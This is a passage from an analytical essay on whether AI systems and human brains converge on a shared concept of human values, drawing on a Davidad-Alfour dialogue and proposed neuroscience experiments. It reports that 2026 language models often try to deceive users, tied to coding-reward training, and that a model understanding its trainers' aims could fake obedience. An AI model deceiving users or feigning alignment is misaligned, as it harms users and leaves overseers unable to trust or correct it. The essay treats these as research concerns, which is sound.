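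Alfour thinks that neither people nor language models have discovered a natural abstraction of good. He points out that models give contradictory moral answers depending on how someone asks. If morality were like computing integrals, he argues, whole classes of moral problems would have agreed solutions. Davidad replies that mathematicians solved simple cases, such as the area of a circle, many centuries before anyone formalized the integral. That is fair, but Alfour is right that a long failure to find agreed solutions is some evidence that none exist. The two also disagreed about abortion, though neither disputed the facts of fetal development. Davidad gave great moral importance to whether a fetus could survive outside the womb, and Alfour did not.

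Much of Davidad's confidence comes from long conversations with the models, and Alfour objects that people's judgement adapts to whatever they spend their time with. Davidad's prediction that much of the confusion about classic moral dilemmas will clear up by 2032 offers a better test. If it does, it will matter how people came to agree, because they might just have consulted the same few models.

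### Knowing what people value and caring about it

A learner could have an excellent concept of human values even if there were no natural abstraction of good. One commenter on Wentworth's view compares values to shapes. Most civilizations would have a concept of a sphere, but few would think of the exact shape of a human body unless they had met people, and any that dealt with people regularly would need that concept. Similarly, a system that has to predict human behaviour has a strong reason to represent what people value, however peculiar those values are. Its prediction errors can correct that representation, because what people choose is a fact outside the system. This makes the third premise plausible as a claim about beliefs.

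However, a system may not form the concept its designers need. McDougall notes that a system able to represent human values could also represent what people *say* about values. If its training relies on human feedback, the concept of what people say will probably fit the training better. Another critic warns that an AI pursuing "human values" as people use those words in the average YouTube video would produce many displays of virtue and little real improvement.

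Having the right concept doesn't make anyone act on it either. A con artist, for example, has to understand a victim's hopes and fears to exploit them. One reply to *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* makes the same point about people in general, who have concepts of complete egoism and complete altruism although their instincts lie somewhere in between. A comment on Davidad and Alfour's dialogue applies it to language models, which may have a concept of good without being motivated by it. Davidad agrees that models in 2026 often try to deceive their users, and mostly blames a stage of training that rewards them for results in coding tasks.

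McDougall argues that a clear concept of what the trainers want would make a system less likely to pursue a crude substitute for that goal, but would also give it what it needs to fake obedience. Wentworth has given alignment by default only a 10–20% chance, even if the model has a simple representation of human values. *Convergence of abstractions* discusses building an optimizer that points to such a representation, but calls this far from a sufficient plan for a safe superintelligence.

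*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* adds that human and AI concepts of goodness might agree in nearly every ordinary case but diverge under strong optimization. Suppose a machine rates a million possible actions and agrees with people about all but one, which it wrongly rates above all the others. A check of 1,000 random actions has a 0.1% chance of including the mistake, but a machine that searches for the highest-rated action will always find it.

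The essay's example from vision is more encouraging. Fort and others trained image classifiers on several resolutions of the same picture at once, and the changes needed to fool these classifiers then made sense to people. Turning an elephant into a dinosaur, for instance, took green colouring and spikes. But the researchers could check a classifier's answers against what people plainly saw, whereas people disagree about what is good in the unfamiliar cases where such a check would be most useful. The essay leaves open whether AI systems' moral abstractions are natural or merely convergent.

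### What a brain experiment would have to show

Finding the same value signal in two brains doesn't test the third premise, because the brains may attach the signal to different things. A useful experiment would have to measure the weights.

To test the claim about beliefs, researchers could ask people who love spicy food and people who hate it to predict what a third person, Anna, will order. If brain activity in both groups tracked Anna's tastes rather than the observers' own, and its geometry matched across observers, the observers would have converged on a concept of what she values. Disrupting that activity should impair their predictions about Anna without changing what they order themselves. Adapting the task for animals that live with people, such as dogs, could show whether other species share the concept. Positive results would support the argument's conclusion, but they wouldn't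 give any observer a reason to want what Anna wants.

The claim about wants needs a different design, in which observers share a world but not their rewards. Under the learning rule above, each observer's values *v* settle at its own rewards *r*, so the difference between observers A and B settles at

‖v_A − v_B‖ = ‖r_A − r_B‖

The premise would gain support if the difference kept shrinking below this level. Experimenters could, for example, raise mice that cannot taste sweetness alongside ordinary mice and track their value signals for sugar as they grow up. If the signals converged, the experimenters would have to rule out that the calories in sugar were rewarding both groups, or that the mice were copying one another's choices. They would also have to measure reward independently of the value signals, which would be difficult. Even then, convergence on the value of sugar would not show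 that brains converge on values such as fairness.

No number of recordings of neural responses to edges, objects or sounds can replace such experiments. Suppose that values can converge only if perception does, and that they have a 10% chance of converging if it does. If new recordings raised the probability of convergence in perception from 60% to 95%, the probability for values would rise from 6% to 9.5%. Even certainty that perception converges would raise it only to 10%.
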